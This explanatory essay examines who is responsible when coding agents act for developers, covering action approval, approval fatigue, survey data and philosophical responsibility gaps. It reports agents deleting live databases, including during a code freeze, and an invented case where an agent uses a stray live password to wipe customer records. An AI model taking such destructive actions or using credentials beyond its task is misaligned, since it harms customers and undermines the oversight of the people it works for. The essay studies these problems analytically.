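# Who decides and who is responsible when a machine acts for a software developer

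## Acting on someone's behalf and being responsible for it

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks in several steps, editing files and running commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of developers said they used AI agents in a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and 59% said so in a smaller follow-up in April 2026.

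Delegation means handing over a task along with some of the choices about how to do it. Law and moral philosophy have old ideas about who is responsible when a person acting for someone else does harm. Those ideas mostly assume that the person can understand an order, refuse it and take the blame. A coding agent also makes choices on the developer's behalf, but no legal system treats an AI system as a person, as Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. When an agent does damage, the people and companies involved have to work out who is responsible, and they may not all mean the same thing by "responsible".

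### From request to result

The work starts with a request in ordinary language. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, divides what follows into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, phases that blend together. The agent works in a loop. A language model reads the request and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is an instruction to search a folder, change a file or run a command. Ordinary software executes the call and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same kind of loop, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

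Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a developer who asks for a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result. The loop ends when the model judges the task complete or needs more information, so the agent usually decides even when the work is finished.

The developer supplies the goal and some limits, and the agent works out the means. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat this as the whole point of the arrangement, because a driverless taxi would be no use to a passenger who had to specify every action on the way. In return, they add, people give up some control over how the task is done.

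Developers get some of that control back through action approval. The agent stops before taking a step, such as running a command, and shows it to the developer, who permits or rejects it. This differs from code review, in which a person checks the code the agent wrote. Wu and colleagues stress the difference because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a secret, without leaving any trace in the finished code.

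Settings and written instructions to the model determine when an agent asks for permission. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints one set of instructions that lets an agent edit files and run tests freely but requires confirmation before it deletes files or drops database tables. The user can waive these confirmations by asking for more autonomy. A model usually follows such instructions, but the instructions themselves cannot block it from deleting data.

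### An invented case

The following case is invented, and it will serve as the running example throughout.

A company keeps its customers' records in a live database and made-up records in a separate test database. A developer asks a coding agent to clear out the old test records. While searching the project's files, the agent finds a password for the live database. It writes a deletion command that uses this password, shows the developer the command and waits for permission. The developer approves the command without reading it, and the company loses its customers' records.

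*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts how an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) describe a less damaging case that their security company came across. Three developers on one team had let their agents act without approval because the confirmations interrupted their work, and their machines held credentials for live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued commands that deleted whole tables from live systems. No live data was lost, because both were temporary tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild. But nothing in the set-up could have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one before the command ran. This is a single anonymised case with unreleased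 records, and Salomon, Shaked and Noga present it as an illustration, not as a measure of how common such arrangements are.

Several parties stand around the invented deletion:

- The provider, meaning the company that makes or sells the agent, trained or chose the model and decided when the agent would stop and ask.
- The developer made the request and gave the permission.
- The employer ran the live database and let a working password for it sit where a developer's tools could read it.
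- A reviewer, the colleague who checks code before the company uses it, would have had nothing to catch, because the deletion changed no code.
- The customers chose neither the agent nor its settings, and they bear the loss.

Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but cannot have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act differently. Not everyone accepts this division. Some philosophers argue that harms done through learning machines can leave a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible. Others argue that certain actions belong to people and machines jointly, a view known as distributed agency.

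### Causes and duties

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. Johnson reprints it in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he insisted that the winter storms were responsible. The courts found him criminally responsible for negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths. The story is easy to follow, even though the same word refers to a duty, a cause, a legal penalty and a moral judgement.

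Causation is the least demanding of these, since even a storm can cause something. Porter and colleagues adopt a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause of an outcome if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for that outcome. In the invented case, one such set contains the request, the stored password, the open route to the live database, the proposed command and the approval. If any one of these were missing, the rest would not delete the records. The developer, the agent and whoever left the password accessible are therefore all causes. Porter and colleagues deliberately leave them unranked to avoid arguments about which cause is the most important. Asking who caused the loss will therefore not rule out many candidates for responsibility.

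Older computer accidents raise the same problem. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients, three of whom eventually died. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) calls this a classic example of the "problem of many hands".

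A duty to prevent a loss exists whether or not the loss occurs. The team with the scratch tables lost nothing, but somebody there arguably ought to have closed the route to the live systems. Porter and colleagues propose that, to be reasonable, a duty should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other tasks. "Read every command before approving it" is clear, but a developer with a deadline and an agent that keeps requesting approval may not be able to do it all day. Salomon and colleagues doubt that more prompts are the answer, because badly placed ones produce fatigue and careless clicking. They would make access to live databases read-only by default and require separate authorisation for destructive commands, which shifts much of the duty from the developer to whoever runs the database.

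### Blame, control and knowledge

Moral responsibility here means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act or its outcome. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that causing the outcome is generally necessary for this but not enough. Johnson gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack and causes a collision, but is not to blame for it.

Philosophers usually add that, to be responsible, a person needs enough control over what they did and enough awareness of what it involved. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these two conditions through Hart back to Aristotle.

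The best-known modern account of the control condition is in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They argue that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two parts. The process that produces the behaviour must be the person's own, which rules out secret brain manipulation, and it must respond to reasons. The person need not have been able to do otherwise. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) imagines steering a car to the right, unaware that the steering is broken and the car would have gone right whatever he did. Fischer argues that he still guided the car and can be responsible for the turn. By the same reasoning, a developer who approves a deletion is not excused just because a hidden fault would have run the command even if they had refused.

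Responsiveness to reasons is harder to settle in the invented case. Fischer's test is whether the person, using the same kind of process that produced the choice, would have chosen differently in a range of situations if given good reason to. A developer who weighs the request and decides to trust the agent passes easily. But if pressing "yes" has become a reflex, a developer acting on that reflex would have approved almost anything on the screen, and the approval starts to look less like a choice. The developer may still be to blame because of something they did earlier. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, discusses a driver who ignores her drooping eyelids, falls asleep and hits another car. She controls nothing while asleep, but her blame for the crash derives from her earlier decision to keep driving. A developer's blame might likewise derive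 from having stopped reading the requests.

The knowledge condition concerns a different excuse, ignorance. In a case of Fischer and Ravizza's that Montminy retells, a man backs carefully out of his garage and kills a kitten. He controls the car, but he isn't to blame because he did not know the kitten was there and had no reason to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what they are doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. The developer knew that a command was about to run and that refusing was possible, but did not know that the command would delete customers' records. How much this ignorance excuses the developer depends partly on how specific the foresight has to be. Some philosophers require a belief that this particular kind of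 harm might follow. Others require only a more general belief, and almost any developer knows that an unread command might destroy something.

The developer could have read the command before approving it. Most philosophers hold that ignorance is no excuse when the person is to blame for it. One encyclopedia gives the example of a man who starts a treadmill while someone is standing on it, having ignored the warning sign above the button. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman objects that if blame requires awareness of wrongdoing, a person is to blame for being ignorant only if they knew at the time that it was wrong to skip the sign or the manual. If they didn't know, that lapse is excused too, unless an earlier lapse explains their ignorance, and the same test then applies to the earlier lapse. By this argument, a developer who gradually fell into the habit of approving commands unread, and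 never thought of it as wrong, would not be to blame.

Many find this far too lenient. One reply is that a belief counts as awareness even when the person isn't thinking about it; otherwise people could avoid blame by not thinking about what they do. Another is that a person can be to blame for what they should have known. Montminy considers a mother who forgets the dog in her hot car while chatting with other parents inside a school. She had all the evidence she needed and was capable of remembering. Her position seems closer to the developer's, provided the displayed command gave some sign of which database it would reach.

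If the command gave no sign of the mistake, reading it would have changed nothing. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, describes a man on a beach who can't be bothered to rescue a drowning child, not realising that the child was already beyond saving. Fischer holds him responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Perhaps the developer is likewise to blame for not reading the command, but not for failing to catch the mistake. But the developer also gave permission, which is an act and not just an omission, and could have refused a command whose target was unclear.

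### Answering for the loss

Accountability is a duty to explain and answer for what happened, and it can exist without blame. (Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean deserving resentment, punishment or a demand for apology.) The employer plausibly owes its customers an explanation of what happened to their records even if nobody there did anything wrong, and the developer owes one to the employer. The deletion may be hard to explain, because the developer never read the command and does not know why the agent used that password. If the company kept the session logs, they may show each step. Salomon and colleagues count it as a weakness in its own right when a company gives an agent serious powers but cannot later reconstruct what it did.

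### Paying for it

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. Rules on compensation differ mainly in whether they require fault.

Negligence is the standard fault-based rule in common-law countries such as England and the United States. According to Porter and colleagues, the person suing must show that the other party owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. A breach is a failure to act as a reasonable person doing the same job would. Much of the customers' case therefore depends on whether a reasonable developer reads every command and whether a reasonable company leaves live passwords in project files.

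Strict liability requires no proof of fault. Johnson defines it as holding someone liable who did nothing wrong and has no causal connection to the event, but the part about causation goes too far. In her own example, a company pays for harm from a defect in its product despite having done everything possible to make the product safe. The company was not at fault, but it is causally connected to the harm because it made the product.

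Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, pay for a wrong committed by another, typically an employee, even if the first party contributed nothing to it. If the developer was negligent, the company may have to compensate the customers however careful its managers were. If only the agent went wrong, vicarious liability does not obviously help the customers, because an agent is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong. With rare exceptions, only the parties who signed a contract can claim under it, and the customers probably signed nothing with the provider. They might instead sue the provider under strict product liability, but they would have to show that the agent was defective. It isn't obvious that an agent is defective if it proposes the wrong command, displays it and waits for a person to approve it.

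## What the developer decides and what the coding agent decides

By the time anyone gives an approval in a delegated task, somebody has already set the goal, made a plan and picked the individual steps. Afterwards somebody reviews the code and merges it, which means adding it to the project's official version. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto published every session he had with a coding agent while building one feature in 2025, so readers can see who made which choice. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) draws on his account.

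### One feature, stage by stage

Hashimoto decided that Ghostty, a terminal program, should tell people about updates without getting in their way. He looked through the documentation of the updating software he meant to use and made a rough plan. Then he asked the agent for a detailed plan and told it not to write any code yet, because his request was vague and he wanted to check the plan before the agent did a lot of work.

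The agent chose many of the individual steps. Once, after Hashimoto had broken the program while restructuring it by hand, he told the agent to fix the errors and went to a meeting, leaving it to decide which files to open and what to change in them. But Hashimoto kept control of the direction. When the agent kept failing and his own research got no further, he changed the design and moved some of the update notices to a corner of the window.

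At the end he asked the agent what he might have missed, reviewed the code himself and merged it. He writes that he does not ship code he doesn't understand. If the agent fixes a bug and he can't follow the fix, he removes it.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds much the same division in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and classified each one as made by the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

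These percentages count every decision equally, so using a live password in a deletion command would count the same as any other execution decision. They also exclude sessions that ran without a person taking part, where the agent presumably decides more.

In a 2026 survey, Ververs and colleagues asked instead who *should* do each of 19 activities. The table gives some of the answers from the 171 respondents who used coding agents. "Person" and "agent" each combine the answers "alone" and "mainly".

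| Activity | Person | Both about equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Developing and criticising the plan | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Designing permissions and safety boundaries | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Writing the code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |

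Respondents gave the beginning and end of a task to the person and much of the middle to the agent. Review is an exception, because as many respondents would leave it mainly to the agent as mainly to the person. Nearly all still want a person to make the final judgement, so some developers would be declaring a change ready after an agent had done most of the review.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles a user can take, ordered by how much the agent does without the user. It illustrates each role with the same request, for a research report on generative AI use in the United States.

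- An operator runs the whole job. The agent suggests search terms, summarises documents on request and offers to complete lines of code, but takes no action until the operator asks for it or agrees to it.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps leaving the reading to the agent and keeping the data analysis. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
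- A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and carries out the work. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but can't edit the results directly.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential step.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

The consultant and the approver both mostly answer the agent's questions, so they can look alike to an observer. Feng and colleagues distinguish them by what the agent asks. A consultant might describe what the finished report should contain, while an approver confirms or rejects a format that the agent has already picked.

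In this account, autonomy is a design decision separate from the agent's capability. A provider can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unsupervised on simple jobs. So before the developer types anything, the provider has decided which roles the product offers.

Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level. Testers would run it alone on a set of tasks and, if it failed, add approvals, then advice, then closer help until it reached a fixed score. The least help that was enough would determine its level. But this seems to measure how much help an agent needs, not how much its provider designed it to ask for.

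A developer can take several of these roles in one session with a coding agent. Hashimoto worked closely with the agent on the plan but was not watching while it repaired his program. A developer who turns off every approval request in Claude Code is still not quite an observer in Feng's sense, because they can interrupt the agent and redirect it.

Ververs and colleagues reject AI autonomy as "a dead end". They argue that agents are tools that follow prompts, and that what matters is whether the agent interprets the prompt as the developer meant it and whether the developer understands the resulting code. That seems too quick, because understanding an instruction perfectly doesn't settle whether the agent may run a command without asking. But they have a point that collaboration varies in more ways than a single scale of autonomy can show. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What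 to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about everyday tasks and found that people often wanted an AI agent to do much of the work while they kept the final say. They describe delegation as a mix of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, each of which a person can hand over to a different degree.

### What developers do with approval requests

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this produces "approval fatigue".

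Wu and colleagues tried to find out how often developers approve actions without close review. In August and September 2026 they recruited users of coding agents through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. The largest group they discarded was 251 responses from people on the social media route who had finished in under 13 minutes. They also removed incomplete forms, duplicates and failed attention checks, and then seven more responses by hand, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

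Survey respondents reported how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Sixty-four percent answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share giving these answers was highest for using the internet or connected services (36%) and lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Wu and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a real one. Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what changed, did approve several sensitive types of action less casually. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

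Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot show whether developers learned of these problems before or after they began reviewing less closely, so it does not establish that the knowledge made them careless.

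These findings are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general. The strict screening may have excluded some honest answers. Approving a familiar, harmless command after a glance can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues count it as a habit, not a mistake. It is more worrying that about a fifth of respondents often let an agent read secrets this way.

The same survey asked respondents to rate, on a five-point scale, how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of activity. Of the respondents, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 34% in planning. Yet the kind of activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while consistent differences between developers explained 27.6%. One developer may supervise agents closely on every activity while a colleague on the same project supervises almost nothing. About 70% of the variation remains unexplained,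 and some of it may come from developers differing in which activities they give agents more autonomy on.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more requests without close review. Wu and colleagues conclude that approval requests may get the least scrutiny from the people who delegate the most.

### Watching instead of approving

Those people may be supervising in some other way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of what people did in Claude Code, which avoids the problem of self-reporting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions the share had risen above 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent,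 from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The technology news site The Decoder played down the change, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than 90% of turns still ran without interruption.

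The rise may have other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic says, and people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Because the product asks for approval by default, some of the shift may come from people changing a setting they never liked. The records cover one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026, and a language model sorted the reasons for interruptions.

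The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone the wrong way, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People seem to interrupt mostly to keep the work on course. A deletion may also finish before anyone can stop it, so watching the agent is a poor substitute for requiring approval before a step that can't be undone.

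The agent also influences when the person decides. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most commonly stopped to offer a choice between approaches. A developer who relies on these pauses lets the agent choose which questions to raise. Anthropic counts the pauses as a kind of oversight, but adds that the agent may not pause at the right moments.

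### Who answers for the code

The four programmers in the 2025 part of Ververs and colleagues' study all kept responsibility for the result, but they met it in different ways. Armin Ronacher reviewed every line as if he had written it himself. Simon Willison thought developers had to deliver code proven to work, and called it a dereliction of duty to leave colleagues to check large untested changes. Hashimoto insisted on a final manual review. Peter Steinberger admitted that he no longer read most of the code and relied on knowing how the whole system fitted together.

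Ververs and colleagues used blog posts and one recorded session, all by experienced early adopters of agents, to predict how the four would have divided most of the 19 activities. They compared these predictions with the 2026 survey. In the survey, 413 people answered at least one question, and 242 remained after the researchers removed those who skipped too many questions, gave identical answers throughout or failed an attention check.

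Most predictions held among the agent users. The two that clearly failed concerned splitting work into chunks that a person can review and judging which information matters for a task. The four programmers had done both themselves, but in 2026 the average answer put these tasks near the middle. Ververs and colleagues plausibly attribute the change to newer agents' better planning and handling of information. However, the comparison is between four experts and a much more mixed group, so part of the change may come from differences between the people rather than the years.

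Developers who use coding agents and those who don't hold similar views on accountability. Ververs and colleagues asked whether a developer who uses an agent should be held just as accountable for defective code as if they had written it themselves. Among agent users who answered, 90% agreed, as did 94% of non-users. Most users (86%) also agreed that the defect could come from an error by the tool, a person or both, so many of them would hold the developer accountable even when the agent introduced the fault.

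However, the question concerned only defective code, not harmful commands. It also didn't cover the provider or the employer, so a respondent could agree that the developer is fully accountable and still think that others are too. The respondents came through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Ververs and colleagues say that the sample doesn't represent any particular population, though German and other respondents gave almost the same answers on accountability.

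Half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. 46% worried about being held responsible for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

### Signing for code an agent wrote

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, and some require contributors to sign for their code. The best-known example is the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Since 2004, its contributors have added a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. The line refers to a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin.

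Whoever signs certifies either that they wrote all or part of the change and have the right to submit it under the project's licence; that it builds on earlier work whose licence, as far as they know, allows them to submit it; or that they received it from someone who had certified the same and are passing it on unaltered. They also accept that the project will keep a public record of the contribution and their name. Maintainers who pass the change along add their own lines, so a finished change usually carries several names.

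The certificate covers where code came from and whether the signer has the right to contribute it, not whether the code works. A contributor can therefore sign honestly for a change that turns out to contain a serious bug.

The Linux kernel's rules on AI coding assistants forbid agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line, on the ground that only a human can legally certify the origin of code. The person who submits the change has to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, sign in their own name and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the agent and the model version.

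It is debatable whether a developer can make that commitment honestly, because a model learns from other people's code and the developer may be unable to tell whether a passage reproduces some of it. In 2025 QEMU, a project that makes software for imitating one computer on another, adopted a policy of declining AI-generated contributions. Its maintainers doubted that contributors could meet the certificate's terms while the copyright and licence status of such code remained unsettled. The kernel project instead leaves that risk with the person who signs.

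A sign-off line identifies whom to ask when something goes wrong, but it doesn't show that the signer read the code, just as clicking "approve" doesn't show that someone read a command. It also covers only what a contributor submits, not what an agent does while preparing the change, such as deleting a database.

### Whether an unread approval is a decision

A developer who approves a command without understanding it has decided to let the agent continue. In the invented case, though, the developer was not choosing between deleting the customers' records and keeping them. One of Ververs and colleagues' respondents described something similar with code review, which got so boring that "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works."

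Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping and list it among the unsolved problems of the approver's role. They also judge an agent that needs a simple approval before it can earn money to be about as risky as one that can earn money by itself. If they are right, an approval that is always given adds very little control.

One reply is that the developer made the real decision earlier, when setting the permissions. They picked the agent, gave it access to certain files and chose which actions it could take without asking. They could consider these choices without a half-finished task waiting for an answer. A developer who turns off approval requests has decided to accept commands they will never read, just as a manager who lets staff spend up to 100 dollars without asking has decided to allow an 80-dollar purchase she never sees.

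This reply works well for harms of a kind the developer could expect. It is weaker when the agent does something the developer didn't have in mind. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with an AI agent called OpenClaw. The students most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor, because an email can't be taken back. Some regretted actions the agent had taken without showing them first, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret". The study was small and its participants were new to such agents, but it shows that someone can hand over a task and still feel they never approved a particular step. Similarly, a developer who lets an agent run commands, expecting it to run tests, has not obviously agreed to let it use any password it finds.

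The developer may also have had limited say over the permissions. The provider sets the defaults, and Wu and colleagues note that many agents apply one setting to a whole session or project instead of a separate setting for each kind of work. An employer may decide which credentials the agent can access. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents complained of being "very pressured" to use an agent that added more work than it saved.

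The reply fits the hypothetical deletion less well than it first seems to. By leaving approval requests on, that developer had kept each decision for themselves rather than agreeing in advance to whatever the agent might run. They then approved the deletion without reading the request, so they did not really make that decision. Having left the requests on makes the unread click harder to excuse, since the setting was there to have somebody look, but it does not make the click a considered choice to delete the records.

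Developers might read approval requests more carefully if the requests were better. Wu and colleagues propose that agents show which files or resources an action will access and what it will change, and that low-risk steps go ahead without a prompt so that the remaining prompts stand out. They have not tested whether these changes would make developers read more carefully. If the request had named the live customer database, the developer would at least have known what they were being asked to decide.

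## Whether a learning machine leaves nobody responsible

A clearer approval request helps only if a person can tell from it what the machine will do. Some philosophers argue that learning machines will sometimes cause harm that no person could have predicted or prevented, and that nobody is then responsible. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His examples include a Mars vehicle, an elevator and a robot pet, but the argument also applies to coding agents with some adjustment.

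### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals specify what they will do in normal use so that the operator can handle them predictably. Matthias describes this as a transfer of control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

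Learning machines upset this arrangement. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator has it while the machine behaves as the manual says, and the manufacturer answers for departures from the manual.
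3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to its surroundings.
4. The manufacturer therefore cannot predict what the machine will do in a particular situation, and the operator has no manual that says.
5. So nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions, and nobody is responsible for them.

In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars by remote control. There is a sandstorm, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle's software stores images of the terrain it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was, and uses both to choose a route. The vehicle falls into a hole again, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable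 and correctly written, and that the vehicle relied on experience it gathered after landing.

Another example is an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns. An executive waits half an hour for it on the 34th floor and misses a meeting, and the delay proves expensive. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the elevator will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that a machine learning by trial and error has to make errors in order to learn, so they are not a flaw that somebody failed to remove.

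He doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines. He also doesn't expect supervision to solve the problem, because nobody would need the machines if a human expert could control each one.

Step 3 doesn't quite describe a coding agent. The model inside it usually stays fixed between releases, so, unlike the elevator, the agent doesn't rewrite itself as it works. But its behaviour depends heavily on what it reads, such as a file containing a live password, and nobody can predict that behaviour by inspecting the model. Matthias describes a gradual loss of control, which grows when programmers train a neural network instead of writing rules, and again when the program acts where they can't observe it. Step 4 can therefore be true of a coding agent even if step 3 is not.

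*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, claiming that it is hard to blame any one individual because the people who build, deploy and use an agent all lack complete control over it. But complete control is a demanding standard, which nobody meets when driving on an icy road. Fischer's guidance control, the source of Matthias's idea of control, does not require it either. And even if it is hard to blame any one individual, several may be to blame.

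### War crimes and the wish to punish

Matthias concentrates on the people around the machine, while Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, also considers the machine itself. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, Sparrow argues, an autonomous system by its nature can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

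The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choice. That leaves the machine, which Sparrow rules out because he thinks responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but not mature enough to be responsible themselves.

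Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. No requirement that strict applies to customer records. His argument for ruling out everyone who might be responsible also depends on how far the machine makes its own choices. If a coding agent is closer to artillery than to a machine that chooses for itself, the developer or employer who deployed it stays responsible.

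His remarks on human approval apply more directly to developers. He grants that the problem does not arise, for now, if a person must approve every use of lethal force. But he also describes a fighter pilot who makes the final decision while relying on a computer to interpret the radar data and mark other aircraft as friend or foe. A developer who reads a command and believes the agent's assurance that it affects only test records is in much the same position.

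Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) examines what happens when people look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it. He distinguishes this "retribution gap" from gaps in compensation, which strict liability or an insurance fund could fill. Paying the customers would not satisfy people who want somebody to suffer for the loss.

Danaher holds that retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary negligence is not enough. If the developer was careless but not grossly negligent in approving the command unread, there could be a retribution gap even in the original version of the deletion case. The developer would be at fault, but not to the degree that angry customers might want.

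Danaher concedes that a strict believer in deserved punishment could see no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. He worries that people whose wish to punish goes unsatisfied may pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) responds by questioning the retributive intuitions behind that wish. If those intuitions are unreliable, it may be more sensible to resist the wish than to find someone to punish.

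### Four gaps in the deletion case

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias identified only one of several problems, and that a machine can cause them without being able to learn. A bureaucracy can divide a decision among so many people that nobody is to blame for it.

They call Matthias's problem the culpability gap. Their example is an avoidable road crash that involves an automated driving system and that no individual could have predicted or prevented. In the invented deletion, by contrast, the developer could have read the command, and the employer could have removed the password.

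A culpability gap requires a case in which everyone involved is more careful, and Matthias's argument depends on such a case. Suppose the employer has searched its systems for stray passwords and restricted the agent's access, and the provider has tested the agent thoroughly for destructive commands. The developer reads the command, which appears to reach only the test database. A previously unseen interaction between two tools sends the command to the live database, and the customers lose everything entered since the last backup.

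The moral accountability gap concerns people's ability to explain their actions to one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis and can't tell the patient the reasons for it. The original deletion leaves such a gap, because even with a complete log the developer might not be able to find out why the agent treated the password as fit to use. The developer caused part of the gap, because someone who had read the command could at least explain why they approved it.

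Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to citizens. When software takes over administrative decisions, discretion moves from case workers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Unlike a private company that lost its customers' records, a welfare office that lost its claimants' records in the same way would owe them a public explanation. To give one, it might depend on a provider unwilling to disclose how its agent works.

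The active responsibility gap opens before anything goes wrong, when people don't realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. If the developer and the database team each assumed that the other dealt with stray passwords, this gap may have existed for months before the deletion. It also covers a developer who knows that they should read each command but can't resist the pressure to finish.

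### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, offers a counterexample to Matthias. If someone uses equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that they can neither predict nor control it, they can be responsible if it hurts somebody. So being unable to predict a machine is not enough to excuse the person who uses it. Nyholm thinks a responsibility gap would also require the machine to be an agent in some substantial sense, and he doubts that most current machines act independently enough of people to count as such agents.

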